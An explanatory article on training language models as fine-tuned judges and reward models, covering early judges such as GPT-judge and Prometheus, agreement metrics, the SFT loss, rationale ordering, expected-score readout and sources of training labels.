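# Supervised fine-tuning of language models as judges and reward models

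## What is a fine-tuned judge?

A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained on labelled examples of evaluation to grade or compare the answers of other language models. It reads a question together with one or more answers and writes a verdict: a score, a "Yes" or "No", or the letter of the better answer. Developers use these judges when they have more free-text answers than people can read and no program that can check them.

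Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE do not fill that gap, because they count the words an answer shares with a reference text. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a question that asks how many albums a band with two would have if it had made two more. The correct answer, "4", gets a ROUGE-1 score of zero, because the reference spells the number out in a sentence. A fragment that repeats the band's name and then breaks off scores 0.30.

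A judge that reproduces human labels on familiar questions may still go wrong on new questions or on a newer model's answers. Even a judge that handles both may be a poor source of rewards for training another model, because training pushes that model towards whatever the judge overrates. Agreement with human labels, accuracy on new questions and models, and usefulness for training therefore need separate tests.

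### One task, automated three ways

Suppose a search assistant answers questions and cites a document for each claim. Its developers want to know how often the document supports the claim.

The quickest way to check whether a passage supports a claim is to use a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that works from instructions alone. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) contains a typical prompt. The model receives the question, passage and claim, and must use only the cited passage to choose one of five labels: fully supported, partially supported, unsupported, contradicted or irrelevant. It must also give its confidence and a reason. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses a coarser scale for much the same task, with 0 for bad, 1 for fair and 2 for good.

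A fine-tuned judge can take the same input, but its developers first collect correctly labeled passages and claims, then adjust the model's weights to make the correct label more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most widely used way to train a judge. A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs a single number for each answer instead of a written verdict. Its developers train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher number.

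### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based judging

The prompt for checking citations is pointwise because it shows the judge one claim at a time. Li and colleagues write a judge's result as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge and C₁, …, Cₙ are the candidates. Judging is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2, and listwise when n is larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a pointwise template for scoring a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and a pairwise template for choosing the better of two responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) has early prompts of both types, and its pairwise prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the decision.

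Pointwise judging is convenient because it doesn't require a second answer, but harder because the judge has nothing to compare the answer with. The drawback of pairwise judging is that a judge can correctly pick the better of two answers even when the cited document supports neither.

Either format can include a reference answer, which helps most with factual questions that the judge could not reliably answer itself. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text, on JudgeBench, a set of hard answer pairs. None got more than 84.6% right when choosing between two answers without a reference. When GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per question and the models only had to check answers against it, eleven reached 90.3–93.4%. Some of that gain comes from the knowledge GPT-5.6 put into the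 references.

The verdict is the final label, and the rationale is the explanation that a judge may write before or after it. A rationale can only influence a verdict that follows it, because a language model generates each word based on the words before it.

### The first fine-tuned judges

Fine-tuned judges predate ChatGPT. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from language models, and wanted an inexpensive way to mark the answers. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on triples of question, answer and true-or-false label. They wrote about 6,900 of the answers themselves as reference answers, and about 15,500 more came from language models and had human labels. The resulting model, GPT-judge, scores an answer by the probability it assigns to "yes" when prompted to say whether the answer is true.

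To test GPT-judge on unfamiliar models, Lin and colleagues left one model family at a time out of the training data and compared the judge's labels with human labels on that family's answers. They report 90–96% accuracy for the largest model in each family. Other results were more mixed, with accuracy as low as 80% for GPT-3 with a prompt for long-form answers. They deliberately included every benchmark question in the training data, so the experiment only tests the judge on new answers to questions it had already seen.

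In 2023 several groups built judges for much broader use, taking their training labels largely from stronger models, known as teachers. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 300,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-3.5. The resulting judge reads two answers and writes "1", "2" or "Tie", with a brief reason and a reference answer of its own. JudgeLM, with GPT-4 as its teacher, came in sizes from 7 to 33 billion parameters. It scores both answers before writing its reasons, so users who need only the scores can skip the reasons, which take longer to generate.

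Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter pointwise judge that takes a reference answer and the user's own scoring rubric, then writes feedback before giving a score from 1 to 5. Auto-J, from *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), handles both single answers and pairs. According to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), Auto-J's training data came from real user queries in 58 scenarios. All four judges are built on base models that are now several generations old.

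### What judges are for

The obvious use of a fine-tuned judge is to compare models. Wang and colleagues built PandaLM to choose training settings. It compared the answers of models that differed in learning rate, optimiser or number of training passes, and they kept the winning settings. Human experts then compared five models trained with these settings against the same models trained with the usual ones. Across 170 instructions, the experts preferred the PandaLM-chosen version 79.8 times on average and the usual version 25.2 times.

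Judges also filter data. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed answers they could safely call accurate or inaccurate, so they had two language models judge each answer independently and kept it only if both gave the same label.

A third use is best-of-N selection. A model generates N answers to one question, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This improves answers without further training of the model that wrote them. A pointwise judge needs N calls. For N = 16, a pairwise judge needs 120 calls to compare every pair, or 15 to run a knockout tournament. Li and colleagues used Auto-J's single-answer ratings for best-of-N selection. If the judge mistakenly scores one bad answer above all the good ones, the user sees the bad one, and a larger N brings more chances of this error.

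Finally, a judge can supply the reward in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats over many rounds. A judge in this role is a generative reward model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes research on judges and research on reward models as gradually converging for this reason.

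### How to test a judge

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match a label. How much accuracy means depends heavily on where the labels come from. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) points out that accuracy on several older preference datasets tops out at 60–70% because the people who labelled them disagreed with one another. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard problems, crowd workers may simply prefer the longer or more plausible answer. Labels from a unit test or a known solution avoid this problem, but they exist only for questions with a checkable answer.

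For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the rankings. On 45 custom rubrics, Kim and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.897 between Prometheus and human graders, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. Correlation is unaffected by constant errors, so a judge that scores every answer one point too high still correlates perfectly with the correct scores. This error doesn't change how models rank, but it can let failing answers meet a pass mark.

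Raw agreement flatters a judge when one label is much more common than the other. TruthfulQA has a clear case. With a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, people marked 87.5% of GPT-3's answers false, so a "judge" that calls everything false would agree with them 87.5% of the time. GPT-judge agreed 93.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

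If GPT-judge called about as many answers false as the people did, its kappa here is roughly 0.71. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the labels were more evenly split and GPT-judge agreed 95.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.90. The raw agreement rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, while the kappas differ by about 0.19.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and to graded scales. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if ratings were assigned to items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The interval version squares the difference between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI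 Agents* (2025) reports an interval alpha of 0.81 among four language models that rated the severity of AI agents' misconduct. Depending on the pair, two of these judges agreed 86.5% to 95.1% of the time on whether a case was severe. Judges can agree closely and still all make the same mistake, so their alpha cannot replace a comparison with trusted labels.

Pairwise judges need one more check, since many favour an answer because of its position. Consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Tan and colleagues use a slightly more lenient rule that also accepts a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other.

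Three public benchmarks recur throughout the research:

| Benchmark | Built by | Task | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | Prefer the better of two answers | 2,985 prompts: chat 358, hard chat 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431 |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | Find the one correct answer among four (except in "ties") | 1,865 prompts: factuality 475, precise instructions 160, maths 183, safety 450, focus 495, ties 102 |
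| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | Find the correct answer of two, in both orders | 350 pairs: knowledge 154, reasoning 98, maths 56, coding 42 |

RewardBench mostly reuses earlier material, such as working code paired with a buggy version. In late 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* cast doubt on its usefulness by finding that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in training. RewardBench 2 takes about 70% of its prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. It offers four answers to choose from instead of two, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. Its "ties" questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A good reward model should rate every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

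JudgeBench pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from GPT-4o to the same difficult question. Using one model for both answers removes most differences of style, so a judge has to find the error. It may also make the benchmark unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge, a bias that Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why train a judge when a strong model will follow instructions?

In 2023 the main reason to fine-tune a judge was to save money. Kim and colleagues estimated that grading four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 items with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000. The smallest JudgeLM could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. Judging can still be expensive when a judge runs many times per question. For best-of-16 selection, Subramanian estimates a cost of $0.0827 per question for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and $0.0051 for a single GPT-5.6 reference plus sixteen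 calls to Jev, a small commercial decision model. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Jev needed no further training for the task, so developers no longer have to fine-tune their own judge just to save money.

Privacy and reproducibility are two more arguments for fine-tuning a judge. The provider of a hosted model receives every question and answer that users want judged, and can change the model without notice, so that old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Running a fine-tuned judge on the developers' own machines avoids both problems, but so does running an openly available model with a good prompt. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found that even the largest open model they tested this way, with 70 billion parameters, could not apply a custom rubric well enough. Open models have improved a great deal since, which weakens this part of the case for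 fine-tuning.

Of the reasons to fine-tune a judge, the one that has held up best is to make it agree with a particular standard. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as a truthful answer and astrological claims about Libras as false, and GPT-judge learned to mark accordingly. Checking citations involves similar choices. If a passage reports that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes and the assistant cites it to claim that coffee prevents strokes, a lenient reader might accept the citation. A second prompt in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* rules it out by requiring that a claim be no stronger than its evidence in relation, scope, certainty, timing or numbers. A standard that fits on a page can go into a prompt like this one. Fine-tuning is more attractive when the standard exists mainly as thousands of past decisions by a team of reviewers, many of them on borderline cases that nobody has managed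 to turn into rules. A judge trained on those decisions also learns the reviewers' mistakes.

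## How does supervised fine-tuning turn a language model into a judge?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into a judge through supervised fine-tuning, developers write each labelled case as a document that ends in the correct verdict, then train the model to predict that verdict.

### One example, step by step

Suppose a reviewer has ruled that the passage about coffee drinkers does not support the claim that coffee prevents strokes. The developers of the citation checker put the case into a fixed template:

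| Part | Text | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the passage supports the claim. | Input |
| Passage | Coffee drinkers in the study had fewer strokes. | Input |
| Claim | Coffee prevents strokes. | Input |
| Question | Does the passage support the claim (Yes/No)? | Input |
| Verdict | No | Target |

The model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

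p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Suppose that before training, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75, "No" 0.20, and all other tokens combined 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. The correct token here is "No", so the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. If the model gave "No" a probability of 0.90, the loss would be 0.11.

A longer target has one such term per token. For a prompt x and a target y of T tokens, the SFT loss is

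L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, minimise this loss averaged over the training examples.

The sum includes only the target's tokens. The model also assigns probabilities to the prompt's tokens, but developers usually mask them, leaving their terms out of the loss. Without the mask, a 500-token prompt would contribute far more terms than a one-token verdict, so the model would mostly be trained to write passages and claims. If the dataset were full of wrong answers, the model would also be trained to write those. Masked text still affects training, because the probability of "No" depends on the passage and the claim.

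*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient of this loss with respect to each logit as the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. In the example, the gradient is −0.80 for "No" and +0.75 for "Yes". The optimiser moves against the gradient, adjusting the model's weights to raise the logit of "No" and lower that of "Yes". A single example changes little, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps with 64 examples in each.

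During training, the model predicts each token of a multi-token target from the correct tokens before it, but in use it continues from tokens it wrote itself. This difference doesn't affect a one-word verdict, but it can matter a great deal for a judge that writes a rationale before its verdict.

Fine-tuning partly teaches a judge the output format. When Zhu and colleagues prompted Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chatbot model, to score pairs of answers, it failed to produce two scores on 77% of the questions, while their fine-tuned judges always produced both. Part of the early advantage of fine-tuned judges over small prompted ones therefore had little to do with better judgement.

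### Updating all the weights or a few

In full fine-tuning, the optimiser can change every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory, since the optimiser has to store extra values for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. Developers can add BA to W after training, so the finished judge runs no slower than the original model.

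*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) trained judges that score answers from 1 to 5, using rank-8 LoRA on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Two passes over roughly 100,000 examples took about 50 hours on a single RTX A6000. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the method with full fine-tuning on eight A100s and got an average correlation with the reference scores of 0.632, compared with 0.650 in the original. The learning rates also differed, so this doesn't prove that LoRA is better, but it gives no reason to use full fine-tuning on a task of this kind.

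### Verdict, rationale, or both

The target can contain more than the verdict. Three forms are common:

| Target | The coffee example |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | No |
| Rationale, then verdict | The passage reports an association, but the claim asserts a cause. Verdict: No |
| Verdict, then rationale | Verdict: No. The passage reports an association, but the claim asserts a cause. |

GPT-judge used the verdict alone, Prometheus puts the rationale first and JudgeLM puts the verdict first. The order decides how the probability of the whole target splits up. For a verdict v and a rationale r, the two orders give

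verdict first: p(v | x) · p(r | x, v)

rationale first: p(r | x) · p(v | x, r)

When the judge gives its verdict before its rationale, the verdict is not conditioned on the rationale, so the rationale can support or contradict the verdict but cannot change it. Even a convincing rationale is therefore weak evidence of why the judge decided as it did. Training on these rationales could still improve later verdicts indirectly, since both depend on the same weights. Testing this would require comparing the judge with one trained on verdicts alone.

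Putting the verdict first saves time because the judge can stop before writing a rationale. The smallest JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes without rationales and 50 minutes with them.

Zhu and colleagues also trained this judge on 3,500 examples in two versions, one that gives its scores before its explanation and one that explains first. Agreement with GPT-4 was 75.9% with the scores first and 75.5% with the explanation first. In both versions, swapping the two answers changed the verdict on about 26% of pairs. With the scores first, these changes favoured the first answer on 19.8% of pairs and the second on 6.7%, compared with 15.1% and 10.6% with the explanation first. Putting the explanation first therefore reduced the bias towards the first answer, but didn't noticeably improve consistency or agreement with GPT-4.

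Some developers have the judge give its verdict first so that the rationale doesn't affect it. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which fine-tunes models to analyse the security of mobile networks, gives this reason for having its prompted judge write four sub-scores before a short rationale. This order makes sense if the scores are already good and a rationale would mostly add noise, but less so for checking a long calculation, where a judge may need to work through the steps before it can find the error.

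### How a long rationale crowds out the verdict

Including a rationale also makes the verdict a smaller share of the training loss. Suppose a target has 150 rationale tokens with an average loss of 0.4 and one verdict token with a loss of 1.61. The rationale contributes 60 to the summed loss, so the verdict accounts for only 2.6% of the total. Averaging the loss over all tokens doesn't change this share.

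Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, ran into this problem with a judge that labels requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. It first writes the best case for each label, then weighs the two cases against each other. Their remedy is to average the loss within each part of the target before adding the parts together:

L = Σ_c λ_c L_c, where L_c is the average loss over the tokens in part c

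The parts include the reasoning, the label, an explanation and the fixed formatting, and developers choose each weight λ. With both weights set to 1, the example above gives 0.4 for the rationale and 1.61 for the verdict, which now makes up 80% of the total. Islam and colleagues report that the exact weights made little difference and that most of the benefit came from averaging each part separately. Their judge was trained on rationales written by its own base model, so it had little left to learn about writing rationales.

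A rationale full of predictable phrases draws much less training signal away from the verdict than its token count suggests. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined the loss on individual tokens in long reasoning texts and found that a minority of tokens with high loss supplied most of the training signal. Many of these tokens marked a change of direction in the argument.

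Removing the rationale from the loss entirely is also risky. Chiang and colleagues trained a judge first on rationales and scores together, then on scores alone. The resulting judge often wrote incoherent rationales, some of them far too long. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, starts with a larger weight on the reasoning tokens and gradually reduces it towards the weight of the answer tokens during training.

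### Generative Verifiers: the probability of "Yes" as a score

A judge that only writes "Yes" or "No" cannot rank two answers that both get a "Yes". The method of *Generative Verifiers* solves this as GPT-judge did, by using the probability behind the word. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to check solutions to maths and word-manipulation problems. In the simplest version, the judge reads a problem x, a solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The target is "Yes" for a correct solution and "No" for an incorrect one. The score is

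r(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, I)

Cross-entropy training pushes this number toward the probability that a solution is correct. Suppose a share q of the solutions that look alike to the judge are correct, and the judge gives "Yes" probability p and "No" the rest. Its average loss on these solutions is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. If 70% of them are correct, a well-trained judge should therefore give "Yes" a probability of about 0.7.

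That estimate depends on how common correct solutions were in training. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. If 90% of the answers in use are correct, the odds of correctness are nine times higher than in the training data, and a score of 0.5 should be 0.9. The correction never changes the order of two scores, so it doesn't affect best-of-N selection. But a citation checker that flags every uncorrected score below 0.5 would raise many false alarms.

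Because the verdict is ordinary text, the same model can also practise solving the problems. The combined loss is

L = L_SFT(verification) + λ · L_SFT(correct solutions)

The first term trains the model to judge solutions, and the second trains it to write correct ones. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues set λ to 1/4 for grade-school maths and 1/3 for word manipulation. Adding the second term improved the verdicts on every task they tried, but too much solution writing made the verdicts worse. It seems plausible that a model can spot mistakes more easily when it knows how a correct solution goes.

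In another version of the method, the judge writes a rationale v before its verdict. It learns from rationales that a language model wrote and the developers filtered for correct verdicts. In use, the judge samples a rationale and the score becomes p("Yes" | x, y, v, I). A different rationale may lead to a different score, so the judge samples K of them and takes the average:

r_K(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ p("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ, I), for i = 1 to K

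Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues call this majority voting, but the method averages probabilities, so its result can differ from that of a vote. If four rationales give "Yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, a vote would give "Yes" by three to one, but the average is 0.425, which is below 0.5.

One of their examples shows why a single rationale is an unreliable basis for a score. Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution says 12%, but the correct answer is 20%. One rationale from the trained judge first rejects a correct step, the one that adds up the hours. It then finds the real mistake, which is that the solution didn't convert minutes into hours, and ends with "No". The same false objection could lead the judge to reject a correct solution. The average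 score over the sampled rationales was 0.25.

Averaging reduces the effect of errors that occur in some of the rationales, but not those that occur in all of them. It also takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues normally used 32 rationales per answer, so choosing the best of 16 answers takes 512 rationales per question. In their tests on grade-school maths, averaging over two rationales was enough to beat a single rationale generated by choosing the most probable token at each step.

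### Reading a score from a scale

The same idea works for judges that give scores from 1 to 5. Suppose a judge has reached the point where it writes the score, and its probabilities are:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The most probable score is 4, and this is what the judge writes if it always picks the top token. The expected score weights each option by its probability:

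1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.30 = 3.8

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) argues that the prediction should be chosen to suit the measure of error. The most probable score has the best chance of being exactly right, but the expected score is better under squared error, which gives large errors more weight. If the probabilities in the table are accurate, answering with the most probable score, 4, gives an average squared error of 1.30, while answering with the expected score, 3.8, gives 1.26.

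Whole-number scores produce many ties when two answers are compared. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most probable score with the expected value across four models and several prompts. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, the most probable scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the expected value picked the better answer 69% of the time.

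Three of the four models were prompted judges. The fourth was Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned successor to Prometheus, in its 7-billion-parameter version.

Writing a rationale first can reduce this benefit. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that rationales narrowed the distribution of scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 with one. Once the model has written one line of argument, the probabilities reflect that argument and little of the earlier uncertainty. When Prometheus 2 scored single answers by expected value, dropping the rationale raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 64.6% to 75.2%. But when it had to name the better of two answers in MT-Bench, dropping the rationale cut its accuracy from 75.4% to 33.4%. The effect of rationales evidently depends on how the judge is used, so developers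 need to test them with the format they intend to use.

Computing an expected score requires access to the token probabilities and is simplest when each score is a single token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking a scale of 1 to 100 to the digits 0 to 9 during training, then converting the result back. For numbers that span several tokens, *RELISH* (2026) describes two alternatives that take more computation, which are sampling many outputs or computing the probability of each candidate number. An expected score also doesn't show how the probability is distributed, so a judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 gets the same score of 3 as a judge that puts all its probability on 3.

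### Teaching a judge that 4 is close to 5

Expected scores change how developers read a trained judge, but cross-entropy training itself takes no account of the distance between scores. Suppose the correct score is 5 and two judges each give it a probability of 0.3. One puts the remaining 0.7 on 4, and the other puts it on 1:

| Remaining 0.7 on | Cross-entropy loss | Expected score | Squared error |
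|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.204 | 4.3 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.204 | 2.2 | 7.84 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, so both judges get the same loss of −ln 0.3. Squared error on the expected score is 16 times larger for the second judge.

Regression-aware fine-tuning makes this squared error part of the training loss. Used alone, it has a weakness of its own. For a correct score of 4, a judge that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 has an expected score of 4 and a loss of zero, though it never gives the correct score any probability. Chiang and colleagues therefore combine it with cross-entropy on the rationale s and the correct score y*:

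L = λ (Σ_y y · p(y | x, s) − y*)² − log p(s, y* | x)

The main experiments use λ = 1. Every rationale in the training data ends with the phrase "So the overall score is", which marks where to read the probabilities.

The developers train the model in two stages. In the first, it learns from rationales written by GPT-4. It then writes a new rationale for every training example, and the developers replace its scores with the original correct ones. In the second stage, they go back to the model as it was before the first stage and train it on the new rationales.

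The results for Mistral-7B show what each ingredient contributes. The figures are Pearson correlations with reference scores, averaged over four test sets:

| Training loss | Source of rationales | How the score is read | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Written score | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4 | Written score | 0.557 |
| Cross-entropy | First-stage model | Written score | 0.521 |
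| Cross-entropy | First-stage model | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Squared error | None | Expected score | 0.623 |
| Combined | GPT-4 | Expected score | 0.556 |
| Combined | First-stage model | Expected score | 0.650 |

The full method improves on ordinary training with GPT-4's rationales by 0.093, and by about 0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B. The combined loss gave no improvement with GPT-4's rationales, and a judge trained with squared error and no rationales came close to the best result. With the first-stage model's rationales, switching from cross-entropy to the combined loss added 0.033. Using the expected score instead of the written one added 0.096 without any change to the training. Some of that gain comes from removing noise, because the written scores were random samples, not the most probable scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that using the expected score added much less, 0.016 for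 Prometheus 2 and 0.001 for an untrained Qwen3-8B.

The new rationales help because they make training more like use. After the first stage, Chiang and colleagues had the judge score its own training examples. Its root mean squared error was 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's rationale, but 0.63 when it was given a rationale it had written itself. The judge had apparently learned to infer the score from GPT-4's rationale, which is much easier than judging an answer. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either kind of rationale. This is worse than 0.12, but it reflects how the judge performs when it has to write its own rationale.

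GPT-4 produced the training scores and at least some of the reference scores in the tests, so a high correlation partly measures how well the judge imitates GPT-4. The correlations also vary widely around the average. The best judge reached 0.931 on the test set that accompanies its training data, but only 0.518 to 0.593 on the other three.

When Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the newer Qwen3-8B, the second stage raised the average correlation only from 0.619 to 0.631, compared with 0.556 to 0.632 on Mistral. On one of the four test sets, Vicuna Bench, it lowered the correlation from 0.599 to 0.505. Their main comparison does not include a Qwen3-8B judge trained with cross-entropy alone, so it cannot show how much the squared-error term helps a newer model. They got a larger improvement, to 0.670, by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for rationales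 that lead to accurate scores.

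## What training data does a judge need?

A judge's training data consists of evaluations that people, models or programs have already made. The judge learns its standard from these labels, including any mistakes in them.

### One complete record

Every example contains a task or question, at least one answer, and a verdict. Most also contain a criterion, which can be a single sentence or a rubric that describes what earns each score. A reference answer and a rationale are optional.

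In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained a family of judges called FLAMe on records like this one, shortened here. The task is close to checking citations.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Answer "Yes" if the article fully supports everything in the summary, otherwise "No". Explain the answer. |
| Source | Tower Hamlets Council plans to sell *Draped Seated Woman*, a bronze sculpture, because of budget cuts. Another Moore sold for £17m this year. |
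| Answer to judge | A Moore sculpture of a woman sitting on a concrete plinth is up for sale. |
| Reference answer | None |
| Verdict | No |
| Rationale | The article doesn't say that the woman is sitting on a concrete plinth. |

The sculpture's title supports the word "sitting", so the plinth is the only invented detail, and that alone justifies a "No". A model trained only on verdicts would need many records to learn that the standard is this strict, whereas the rationale shows the problem directly.

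For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues also gave each record a description of every score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that would earn a 5.

### Where the labels come from

| Source of labels | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Paid time, especially for experts in fields such as law or medicine | Careless mistakes and real differences of opinion |
| Teacher model | A few cents per label | The same bias throughout the dataset |
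| Checkable answers | Computing time | Correct answers in an unexpected format, and lucky answers from bad reasoning |
| Deliberately corrupted answers | Writing and checking each corruption | Corruptions that fail or leave a telltale clue |

Vu and colleagues collected 5.3 million judgements that earlier researchers had published, instead of paying for new human labels. They still spent three to four hours on each dataset, reading the original paper, asking its authors about ambiguities and writing instructions for the judge.

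Human labels contain a good deal of disagreement. Zhu and colleagues cite 82% as the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. If two annotators each pick the better of two answers with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 82% when a = 0.9, so on these assumptions about one label in ten is wrong. A majority vote of three annotators would be right 97% of the time, at three times the cost. The improvement is smaller if annotators tend to fall for the same fluent but wrong answers.

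Reviewers sometimes disagree about examples that have no correct label. Suppose three of five reviewers accept a citation. Training on the majority label teaches the judge to answer "Yes" with confidence. If the developers instead keep all five votes as separate examples, the loss is lowest when the judge assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.6, so the judge's score reflects how divided the reviewers were.

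Labels from a teacher model are much cheaper than human labels. Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 labels, or four cents each. But the teacher's errors are harder to remove. Careless human mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a teacher's bias toward long answers affects all its labels, so adding more of them reinforces the bias. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Vu and colleagues, who trained FLAMe only on human judgements, note that some providers forbid customers to use their outputs to develop competing models.

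When a program can check the answer, nobody has to label solutions by hand. For *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 grade-school maths problems and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem, which gives up to about 230,000 labelled solutions. The program checks only the final answer, so it accepts a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

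Developers can also choose the label first and write an answer to fit it. To get an unsupported claim for the citation checker, they could change the supported claim that coffee drinkers in a study had fewer strokes to "Coffee prevents strokes". Some edits will fail and leave the claim supported. Others will follow a pattern that reveals the label. If most of the corrupted claims contain "prevents", the judge can learn to reject claims with that word without reading the passage.

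### Filtering a teacher's rationales

Most labelled datasets have no rationales, so developers often ask a teacher model to write a rationale and a verdict for each example. The usual quality check is rejection filtering, which keeps a rationale only if its verdict matches the known label.

This works well when the verdict is hard to guess, but a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time by chance. Suppose the teacher finds the real reason in 60% of cases and otherwise writes a plausible argument for a randomly chosen verdict:

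| Possible verdicts | Rationales that pass | Share of those based on a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 68% | 12% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.7% |

With two possible verdicts, a quarter of the rationales that pass are based on a guess. Training on those rationales teaches the judge to write arguments unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by giving the teacher a reference solution along with the problem and the solution to be checked. They told it to use the reference to find any wrong step, then kept the rationales with correct verdicts. They left the reference out of the judge's training inputs because the judge would not have one in use. Any generated solution with the right final answer could serve as the reference, so it didn't have to come from a stronger model. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions to be checked and the rationales.

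Another filter targeted mistakes by the answer-checking program. It discarded all of a solution's rationales if half or more of them disagreed with the program. This removes many solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning, as long as the teacher detects the bad reasoning more than half the time.

Judges did better when trained on rationales written with a reference than on rationales written without one. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, possibly because different rationales contain different errors, so the judge is less likely to learn any one error.

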